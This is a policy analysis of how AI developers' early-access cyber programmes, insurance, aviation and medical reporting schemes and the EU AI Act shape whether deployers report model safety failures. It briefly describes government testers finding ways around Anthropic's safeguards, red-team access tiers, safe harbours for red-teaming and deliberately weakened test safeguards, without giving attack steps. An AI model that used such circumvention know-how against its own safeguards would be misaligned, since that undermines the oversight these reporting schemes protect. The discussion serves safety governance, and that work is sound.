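Anthropic's work on open-source software offers better evidence because outsiders checked some of it. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of those had been fixed.

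The security writer Bruce Schneier found the report unconvincing. He complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic expected readers to trust it without the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. For many flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Until then, an outsider can't judge whether the flaw is serious. By October software makers had released more than 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws that the partners and Anthropic had reported.

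There is also no comparison group. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model, but its staff may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic could have made a comparison by asking the 150 partners who joined in June what they had found with ordinary models in April and May, while the first partners had Mythos Preview. The comparison would have been rough, because the newcomers came from different industries.

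A better comparison would still mostly measure how well the model finds software flaws. To learn whether early access makes deployers more willing to share safety information, someone would have to compare what members and similar non-members tell the developer about the model's own failures. Neither company has published such a comparison.

### Whether deployers' findings have changed a release

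There are few clear public examples of a deployer's test changing a safeguard or delaying a launch. The better-documented cases involve government testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American and British government bodies found ways around the company's safeguards before and after release. Anthropic fixed several weaknesses and, after one finding, restructured the safeguard. This is Anthropic's own account and it reports no delayed launch, but it links specific tests to specific changes.

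Those testers had much better access than an ordinary deployer. They could try models with no safeguards, test protections before release and see the scores Anthropic's classifiers gave each attempt. They also didn't depend on Claude to run a business.

Deployers have changed the terms on which developers monitor them. Anthropic redesigned its data storage after customers objected to the June rule, and ARC Prize refused to run its private tests under that rule. These customers influenced Anthropic by objecting to its terms rather than by finding that a model was dangerous.

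Feedback from deployers may also push developers to loosen their safeguards. OpenAI invites Daybreak members to contact its support staff when its safeguards unexpectedly block a clearly defensive request. Members have an obvious reason to report a block that stops their work, but little reason to report that the model helped with a request it should have refused, since they may lose nothing when that happens. A developer that relied on these reports would hear mostly that its safeguards were too strict, and would loosen them unless it looked for wrongly allowed requests itself.

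### Making bad news safe to report

Early access gives deployers a reason to take part in testing, but the fear of losing it can discourage them from reporting what they find. A security firm might earn $500,000 a year from work it can do only with a restricted model, then discover that the model will carry out an attack it should refuse. If the firm sees a 10% chance that reporting this will lead to the loss of a year's access, it expects to save $50,000 by keeping quiet. Even a developer with no wish to punish the firm might withdraw the model from everyone while it repaired the safeguard, or tighten its filters until they blocked the firm's legitimate work.

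The firm may report the problem anyway, especially if an attacker could use the same weakness against its clients. But the published terms offer little reassurance. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after correcting an error in its verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

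A developer could promise that a good-faith report will never count against a member, and assign reports and access decisions to separate teams. It could also pay for reports. In the example, a bounty of more than $50,000 would make reporting the better choice even for a firm that cared only about its own income.

A developer could plant flaws to check whether deployers report what they find. For example, it could secretly weaken five safeguards in an isolated test version. A diligent tester with a 60% chance of finding each one independently would miss all five about 1% of the time, so a deployer that reports none probably either didn't look very hard or chose not to report what it found. The developer wouldn't know which, but it would have a better idea of how far to trust that deployer's clean results.

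### Who pays

Anthropic paid much of the computing bill for Glasswing. Its $100 million in credits would come to $500,000 each if 200 organisations shared them equally. Partners that used up their credits could continue at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through a cybersecurity grant programme. In August Anthropic added a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

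Credits help keep testing honest because a deployer receives them whatever it finds, but they pay for running the model and not for the people who check its findings. Anthropic identified verification and repair as the bottleneck, and some open-source maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of imbalance when a reward covers only one part of a job. Anthropic's $4 million in cash donations to open-source security organisations addressed verification and repair, but the sum is small compared with the credits.

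The cost of staff time matters more if deployers test safeguards as well as their own software. A bank may gladly pay its engineers to look for flaws in its own payment system, but the benefit of finding a flaw in Claude's safeguards goes mostly to Anthropic and to potential victims elsewhere.

### Confidentiality and publication

Anthropic wrote confidentiality protections into its Glasswing agreements because the deployers wanted them. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. The protections probably made joining easier, but a flaw in one company's software may also exist in another's, and the second company can't repair it if nobody is allowed to tell it.

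Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic to reconsider the restrictions, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, the media or the public. Partners must follow responsible-disclosure practice, which usually means giving the software's maker time to fix a flaw first. Anthropic lets each partner decide whether to share, so a company that fears embarrassment can still keep a finding to itself.

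The new permission clearly covers software flaws, but it's less clear whether a partner could publish a report that Claude's own safeguards had failed. Anthropic has given some outside researchers stronger publication rights. In a 2026 project with groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, the contract let Anthropic review the researchers' work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, details that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. But Anthropic chose which data the researchers received, and it asked for some corrections to their descriptions of its method.

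A similar clause would suit deployers that test a model before release. It would stop the developer from suppressing an unwelcome conclusion but let it delay publication of instructions that an attacker could copy. The developer would still have considerable influence because it controls the data, and a tester can't report a failure in a part of the system that it never saw.

### Protection for good-faith testers

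A right to publish is of limited use to testers who fear being sued or losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections for people who study AI models in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow rules on responsible disclosure. Under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. Someone independent of the developer would help decide who qualifies or hear appeals, so that the developer could not protect only the researchers it liked.

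The account protection matters because a safety test can look like misuse. To show that a model will help write ransomware, a tester has to ask it for ransomware. An automated system may then close the account before anyone reads the tester's explanation, and a promise not to sue wouldn't restore it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. A trick that defeats one developer's model may work on another's, so a deployer that tells only its own supplier may leave other companies' users exposed.

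Developers have adopted parts of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. Anthropic described public bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, as part of its testing in 2025. OpenAI makes case-by-case exceptions to its ban on unsolicited safety testing. Both companies also run cyber programmes that let approved security professionals use AI for authorised attacks on other software. These arrangements mainly protect people the developer has invited or approved, while Longpre and colleagues also wanted to protect those it had not. The published descriptions of the two cyber programmes contain no general promise to exempt from penalties a member that probes the model's own safeguards and reports what it finds.

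A developer's safe harbour would not stop a hospital from suing if a test got out of hand and broke into its network.

### The advantage to those inside

Limited access can favour large companies that are already ahead. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both security companies, while smaller competitors had to wait. Glasswing began 63 days before the general release of Fable 5, and about six months before Anthropic opened Mythos models to a wider range of verified defenders. A partner that sold security products could use that time to improve them and tell customers that it had tools its rivals lacked.

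Meeting the entry conditions also costs a small firm more relative to its revenue. To join Anthropic's Red Team tier, a testing firm without a recognised industry credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. It also has to meet security requirements such as background checks and company-controlled devices. These precautions are sensible for a tier in which the safeguards blocked none of the 50 simulated attacks, but a start-up in its first few months can't meet the registration requirement, however honest and skilled its founders are.

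OpenAI also offers its own tools for scanning code and testing defences, and Anthropic sells Claude Security. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from using their access in products for customers, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for those that let customers prompt the model. A small security company might reasonably worry that its supplier has kept the most valuable uses for itself.

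Anthropic says in its defence that it began with organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. For most of the partners that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. OpenAI has emphasised broad access more from the start, and said it wanted to make its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

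The argument for starting with critical software is strong where many people share the benefit. For example, a repair to Linux or Firefox protects a partner's competitors as well as the partner. The argument is weaker where a bank repairs its own private systems, because a rival bank gains nothing and may become the easier target.

Both companies have since opened their lower tiers to individuals, and Anthropic aims to answer those applications within two days. The top tiers remain much more restricted. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, which users need for reduced refusals from its newest models, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for its highest tier with the US government, so a foreign company's chance to test its own power grid may depend partly on a government it can't hold to account.

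## Evidence from insurance and from safety reporting in other industries

Airlines, hospitals and companies hit by hackers have long had to decide whether to tell others about a failure when someone might use the information against them. AI deployers now face the same choice, but there is little evidence so far of how they behave under different reporting rules. The other industries provide more, though its quality varies a good deal and none of it comes from a controlled experiment.

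### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

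The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a confidential reporting scheme and asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, describes what happened on a form with an identification strip. NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot for more detail before stamping it with the date and returning it as a receipt. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

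The FAA promises not to use the protected reports in enforcement. It may still hear about the altitude error from another source, and it can then record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
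- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Under a "should have known" standard, a pilot cannot gain more time to report a problem by not looking for it. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, have to report a compromised account only once they believe there is a problem.

For the pilot, filing a report doesn't raise the chance of punishment, and it lowers the penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. If the FAA has a probability *q* of finding out anyway and the penalty would cost the pilot *S*, reporting is worth *q* × *S*. With a 20% chance of discovery and a suspension that would cost $30,000, reporting is worth $6,000. The AI deployer in the earlier example was in a much worse position, because sharing its records doubled the chance that a victim could prove fault.

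But the pilot's reward depends on *q*. If the FAA had no other way to discover violations, a promise to waive the penalty would be worth nothing. A developer that can't see a deployer's traffic on Amazon Bedrock has the same problem. It can promise not to suspend deployers that report misuse, but a deployer that says nothing already runs little risk of suspension. Leniency works better alongside some independent monitoring.

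Regulators can also find immunity too generous. The scheme's original immunity was broader, and by the end of the 1970s the FAA believed that it was hindering enforcement. The aviation community strongly opposed a proposal to narrow the immunity.

NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, and usually gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, about half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 safety alerts. Since the scheme began, it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA credits the reports with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But it says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

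The number of reports is a poor substitute for that figure. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports to a similar programme for charter operators fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation that runs the programme suggested better weather, safer flying or less willingness to report as possible explanations. An AI developer whose incident reports fell after it introduced a new safeguard would have the same trouble telling whether the safeguard had worked or people were reporting less.

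### How airlines share flight data

Airlines can partly solve this problem with the data aircraft record automatically. If the recorders show 100 unsafe approaches and pilots report 30, the airline knows it is hearing about fewer than a third of them.

Pilots and airlines resisted such programmes at first. According to AVweb's *FOQA*, they feared FAA penalties, public disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and lawsuits in which the other side could demand the data. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines with approved programmes must give the FAA aggregate data. Under FAA guidance, they should remove anything that identifies the airline before the data leaves the premises, and a separate rule restricts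 public release. These protections limit what the FAA does with the data, but they don't settle whether an injured passenger can obtain it from the airline through a court.

By 2008, 20 American airlines routinely analysed flight data, while 61 had programmes that acted on pilots' written safety reports, according to Rosenkrans (2008). Legal worries may explain some of that gap, but so may the cost of equipment and analysts. Rosenkrans wrote that these airlines had achieved measurable safety improvements. Airlines that set up such programmes were probably already more careful than average, so the programmes may account for only part of the improvement. Airlines also had no robust way to compare themselves with the rest of the industry until 2008.

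The FAA also treats companies leniently when they report their own violations. Under *AC 120-66C* (2020), it forgoes enforcement if the company detects the violation itself, discloses it, and promptly takes steps to prevent a recurrence. A developer could adopt almost the same rule for deployers that report a fraudster among their users and close the account.

Other features of aviation are harder to copy. Pilots are on board, so an accident threatens them as well as their passengers. A crash can frighten travellers away from every airline, which gives competitors a reason to help each other, whereas a software company may win customers when a rival's AI assistant fails. Airlines and pilots also deal with the same regulator for decades. AI deployers range from global banks to start-ups that schedule dental appointments, and many need no licence that a regulator could suspend. An airline's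 identity is also easier to hide in a table of landing speeds than a law firm's identity is in prompts about its client's merger.

### Admitting medical errors

A hospital that admits an error provides evidence against itself, much as a deployer does when it shares an incriminating log. Despite this risk, the University of Michigan Health System began in July 2001 to admit fault and offer compensation whenever its investigation found that a medical error had harmed a patient. If it found no error, it explained its reasoning and contested the claim. By February 2003 it had fully integrated the programme with its patient-safety work.

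Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims made between July 1995 and September 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*. The table compares monthly averages from before the programme began with those from after it was fully introduced. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the change could plausibly be due to chance.

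| Measure | Before | After | Ratio, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44–0.95) |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22–0.58) |
| Claims without a lawsuit per 100,000 patient encounters | 4.90 | 3.77 | 0.77 (0.52–1.14) |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 | 0.41 (0.26–0.66) |

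The average cost of a lawsuit also fell, from about $406,000 to $228,000, and the median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. Thirty-five of the later claims were still open at the time of the analysis. Even if all of them had become lawsuits, the yearly number of lawsuits would have fallen from about 39 to 23.

These results are evidence against the fear that admitting error leads to unlimited payouts, but they do not establish that admitting errors caused the savings. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study, and the study had no comparison hospital. The safety work that accompanied the programme may also have prevented some injuries.

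It is also unclear whether patients did better. The hospital system paid about 53 claims a year before the programme and 32 a year afterwards, and the share of closed claims that it paid fell from 50.5% to 42.8%. Its doctors could have been making fewer mistakes, or patients could have been accepting small offers before they had spoken to a lawyer. The researchers counted claims, not injuries, and could not tell which claims had begun with the hospital's own disclosure.

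Later evidence shows smaller benefits. In 2018, Kachalia and others compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with hospitals that had none. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other results did not change significantly, and liability did not worsen at any of them. Disclosure therefore seems not to raise a hospital's costs, though it may not lower them much.

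The structure of Michigan's hospital system made it easier to admit errors. The system had a closed medical staff, its own captive insurer and a practice of settling claims in the institution's name. Individual doctors therefore rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments, and the system kept most of the savings from admitting errors. By contrast, an AI accident may involve a developer, a cloud intermediary, a deployer and an insurer for each. A deployer that admits fault may expose the others to liability, and liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

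The supply chain for medical devices is more like AI's, because hospitals use products that other companies make. American hospitals must tell the manufacturer within ten working days when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and must also tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths. Many events still go unreported, which is one reason the agency warns that its public database can't be used to work out how often a device fails.

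One reason is that a device failure gets reported only if someone suspects the device. Staff on a busy ward may blame a nurse for a wrong dose that the infusion pump caused. Similarly, a payment to the wrong supplier could come from the AI model, the accounting program's code or the bookkeeper. A legal duty to report model failures would do little when the deployer never realized that the model had failed.

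### Cyberattacks without written reports

A company that suffers a cyberattack usually hires specialists to find out how the attackers got in. In the United States, its lawyers often hire them instead, because attorney–client privilege, or a related protection for material prepared for litigation, may then keep the findings out of court. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the consequences in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), using 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

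None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many lawyers pointed to a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, which made them doubt that they could keep such reports from plaintiffs. One of them had used written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling and used them at most 25% of the time afterwards.

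Courts have since given lawyers more reason to be careful. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarises advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig that companies should assume privilege will not cover their communications with investigators, and should discuss important findings by phone where possible.

The reports that exist include too few of the worst mistakes, because lawyers were more willing to commission one when the victim had good security and less willing when the investigators had found serious failings. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing, because if an investigator lists nine repairs and the client makes only three, people harmed by the next attack can point to the other six.

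The lawyers had some reasonable arguments. Early theories about an attack are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive decided that the attackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that the attack had begun before they compromised that computer. Many lawyers also thought that spoken advice was enough. Investigators mostly disagreed, and one said he would not read 7,000 internet addresses aloud.

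Fear of lawsuits had less effect on security testing before an attack. Most interviewees thought companies still tested their defences because the benefit far outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers toned down alarming results, however, and one told a security firm to leave a damning report in draft. Liability may also harm AI evaluations before release less than records of what went wrong afterwards, though deployers' lawyers are still likely to soften the evaluation findings.

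Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, or whether missing reports led to more attacks. The researchers used a note-taker instead of recording audio because participants were uncomfortable with being recorded. But they spoke to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so they reached much of the group that sets the industry's habits. They also sent participants a summary of the findings and received mostly agreement.

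Breaches of payment card data are an exception. Card industry rules, which merchants accept by contract, require a certified investigator to examine the breach and share the results with the industry's council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for the card companies and another for its lawyers. Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the first, and a court protected the second from disclosure.

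A developer could write a similar clause requiring the deployer, after a serious incident, to let a certified outside investigator examine its logs and send the developer a report. A deployer that competes with the developer might prefer this to handing over its logs. But card companies can insist on such a clause because a shop that can't take cards loses most of its customers. The dispute over data retention suggests that an AI developer may not have that much leverage for long.

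Of these cases, cybersecurity probably applies to AI most directly. If a thief used a stolen key to attack a hospital, the software company might well call the same lawyers and investigators who handle cybersecurity incidents. AI systems differ in that they can produce logs automatically, so a lawyer can't simply ask people to write less. But the lawyer can recommend zero data retention before an incident, and can still discourage people from writing down what the logs mean.

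### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer could charge less to a deployer that shares its logs or passes safety tests, and refuse claims from one that switched off its safeguards. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can use tools like these to control risky behaviour, sometimes better than the government can. Daniel Schwarcz, who co-wrote the cybersecurity study, and Kenneth Abraham replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to do so.

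The optimists have some historical support. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new dangers of electricity. They also credit a project that pooled medical malpractice claims with helping to reduce deaths sharply. In both cases the insurers or doctors shared what they learned. An insurer that studies accidents on its own has to pay for the research, and its competitors may then copy the results.

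Cyber insurance, the closest precedent for AI, is less encouraging. Schwarcz and colleagues called the evidence that insurers improve their customers' security "quite limited", and found that insurers almost never received written findings from the investigations they paid for. Customers' lawyers worried that an insurer might use the findings to deny the claim or raise the premium. Several interviewees thought that insurers hesitated to insist on written findings because they could lose business.

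The insurers also had their own reason not to want the documents. They typically cover lawsuits as well as the cost of the investigation, so a report that helps plaintiffs costs them money. Some policies list an emergency number that goes straight to a law firm. An insurer can reduce its payouts by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove. In the earlier example, an insurer that had taken over the companies' entire liability would have saved nothing from shared records either, so it would have had no reason to offer a discount.

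A few insurers had begun to push customers harder for information. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and the customer handed it over. Another had drafted a policy that required customers to share every report, but was not yet promoting it. A third talked to customers after paying their claims, hoping they would then speak freely. The customers often stayed guarded, even though the insurer could, and sometimes did, refuse to renew their policies.

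Some insurers were not ready to use the information anyway. One said most insurers did not know how to read an investigator's report. An underwriter whose company had lost heavily to ransomware in 2020 said the company had rebuilt its approach from the underwriter's own understanding, without real data.

### What insurers ask of AI deployers

According to Trout and colleagues, insurers cover most of the risk of damage by AI agents unintentionally, through ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention AI. This is called silent coverage. Because insurers haven't priced this risk, a deployer that monitors its agents carefully pays no less for coverage than one that doesn't.

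Insurers have started to exclude generative AI from their policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for it that took effect in January 2026. A blanket exclusion doesn't reward monitoring, since it removes coverage from careful and careless deployers alike. It makes deployers with plenty of assets more cautious, but it has little effect on those with too few assets to pay a judgment, and their victims lose a source of compensation. An exclusion that applied only to deployers without logging or outside tests would give insured deployers a better reason to cooperate with safety evaluations.

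Trout and colleagues describe policies that expressly cover AI as early and inconsistent. They want insurers to go much further by setting premiums partly on evaluation scores, requiring regular red-team tests, and working with model developers to track how customers use AI and whether their controls are on. Their proposals deserve some caution because many of Trout's co-authors work for insurers or brokers, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and certifies them against its own standard, AIUC-1. People at Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the authors, although authorship does not imply they endorse every claim.

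The case for evaluation scores is that accident records go out of date too quickly. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy if the deployer kept switching to the newest model. A test of the current system may well be a better guide to risk than last year's claims.

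Someone still has to show that the scores predict losses. Suppose 1% of high-scoring deployers and 2% of low-scoring ones make a claim in a year. An insurer would need about 2,300 deployers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few insurers are likely to have that many comparable customers, so insurers would probably have to pool their data. Until they do, a discount for a good score may mainly encourage deployers to prepare for the test.

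Insurers would get better information by monitoring deployers through the developer, but deployers would have a new reason to avoid being monitored. A safety alert that now leads to a question from Anthropic could also raise the deployer's premium. An insurer could follow the FAA's example and promise never to use alerts against a customer that acted on them promptly.

One proposed exclusion could discourage the reporting that developers need. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers exclude losses they can't yet absorb, such as those from failures of a model's developer. Depending on the policy's wording, a deployer could lose its cover if the model was at fault. It would then have good reason not to tell the developer in writing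 that the model had caused the accident.

Their proposal on investigations is more promising. Insurers would require a structured report on the cause of an incident before settling a major claim, much as the card companies do after a breach. An insurer that did this alone might lose customers to competitors that didn't require a report. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, could reduce that problem by asking all insurers for the reports. But the reports might help plaintiffs, so insurers that also pay for lawsuits may be reluctant to require them.

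Trout and colleagues also propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's database of aviation incidents and run by NIST, the American standards agency. NIST would be a neutral recipient, as NASA is. But pilots have an incentive to report to NASA because the FAA may then spare them a penalty. AI deployers would have no comparable incentive to report to NIST unless a regulator or a developer agreed to treat companies that report more leniently.

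## Laws that require or reward cooperation

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses an AI system in a high-risk area will have to report serious incidents to the company that supplied the system, whatever their contract says. Elsewhere, the Act only requires companies to have a written contract and lets them decide most of its terms. Very little of the information has to reach the developer of the underlying model, even when the fault lies in the model.

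### Who has to tell whom

The Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing and those that serve as safety components of products such as medical devices. Suppose a recruitment-software company uses Claude to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it under its own name to a supermarket chain. The software company is a deployer in the ordinary sense because it builds Anthropic's model into a product, but the Act treats it as the "provider" of a high-risk system. The supermarket is the Act's "deployer", and Anthropic supplies a component.

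The accounting assistant from the earlier examples is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about invoices is not on the Act's list. So most of the duties below would not apply to the company that sells it, even if a thief used its access key to attack a hospital.

The table follows the law as amended in July 2026. The European Commission publishes the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* and companion pages. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

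| Information | From | To | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring results, where relevant | Supermarket | Software company | Article 26, whatever the contract says |
| Serious incidents | Supermarket | Software company first, then any importer or distributor, and the authorities | Article 26, whatever the contract says |
| Technical help and information needed for compliance | Anthropic and other suppliers | Software company | Article 25, through a written agreement |
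| Serious incidents | Software company | National authorities | Article 73, whatever the contract says |
| Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Anthropic | AI Office and national authorities | Article 55, whatever the contract says |

Anthropic receives nothing under these rules unless it also sells the finished system.

### What the supermarket must do

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the supermarket must monitor the tool according to the software company's instructions. If the supermarket has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the software company and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately.

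The supermarket has to report an incident only after identifying it, a weakness shared by Anthropic's rule on compromised accounts. But the Act also requires the supermarket to look for problems, so a supermarket that never checks the tool is breaking the law even if it has nothing to report.

The supermarket must also keep the logs that the tool generates automatically, as far as it controls them, for at least six months. That is much longer than the 30 days that Anthropic and its customers fought over in 2026, but the two kinds of record differ. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks, and those logs need not contain every prompt and output. The supermarket has to send its logs to someone only if they have the legal power to demand them and ask for them.

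Two groups of deployers have lighter duties. A bank counts as meeting the monitoring duty if it follows the internal-governance rules in EU financial law, and police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data. Banks were also among the customers that objected most to Anthropic's retention rule, so the general monitoring duty gives developers the least extra help with customers whose data is already hardest to get.

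Some anecdotal evidence suggests that deployers haven't understood their duties under the Act. A consultant who prepares companies for the Act wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many of these companies read a duty like this one and conclude it is "the vendor's job". The consultant sells help with this problem and doesn't say how many companies reached that conclusion.

### What the software company must do

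The software company must keep collecting and analysing data on its tool's performance. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, this data "may be provided by deployers". That wording doesn't give the software company a right to demand any particular record from the supermarket, so a careful company will write such a right into its sales contract.

It has another reason to do so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities: two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for the rest. Each period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If those words mean that the supermarket's knowledge can start the period, and the supermarket takes 12 days to pass on a complaint, the software company has three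 of the 15 days left. The words may instead apply only when the supermarket can't reach the software company and has to report the incident itself. A contract requiring notice within 24 hours would protect the software company on either reading.

After reporting, the software company must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could hide the cause. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often kept the findings of cyberattack investigations out of writing. That would be harder here, because the investigation must include a risk assessment and the company must cooperate with the authorities.

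The reporting chain still leaves out Anthropic. If the tool rejected hundreds of qualified applicants because of a flaw in Claude, the supermarket would tell the software company, the software company would tell the national authority, and the authority would tell the Commission. Schnurr points out that Article 73 does not require companies along the supply chain to cooperate in the investigation. The software company would probably contact Anthropic anyway to get the flaw repaired. It would have less reason to do so if it could work around the flaw itself, and then other companies that use Claude might never hear of it.

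### When the duties begin

None of the deployer duties in Article 26 apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them along with the supplier agreements in Article 25. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety laws.

The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The software company's duties to monitor its tool and report incidents are in Chapter IX (Articles 72 and 73), so they formally began on 2 August 2026, 16 months before the rules that determine whether the tool is high-risk. It is hard to see how an authority could enforce these duties before those rules apply.

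If a company puts its tool on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the tool's design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch in November 2027 and avoid those rules for years if it left the tool unchanged. A product built on a frontier model is unlikely to stay unchanged for that long, since developers replace those models every few months, but the Omnibus does not settle whether swapping one model for another counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

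Official guidance has been late too. The Commission was supposed to explain Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it published a draft for consultation on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain (European Office of Cyprus, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*). The template for monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, which would give companies three months to use it.

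### What model developers owe their customers

Article 25 requires a written agreement between the software company and anyone who supplies part of its high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplied items, which makes clear that a developer such as Anthropic can be covered. It also made breaches punishable by fines.

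The developer owes this duty to its customer, so a developer that wants logs or incident reports in return has to ask for them, which it can do when the two draw up the compulsory agreement. For example, Anthropic could offer detailed test results on how Claude treats applicants of different ages, and ask the software company to report any pattern of unfair rankings. The software company could refuse and would still be entitled to the help it needs for compliance.

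The Act is more specific about the help an original provider owes a customer that becomes the new provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose. If the supermarket bought a general office assistant and used it to rank job applicants, the assistant's original provider would have to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give the access needed for testing. Article 25 exempts an original provider that has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

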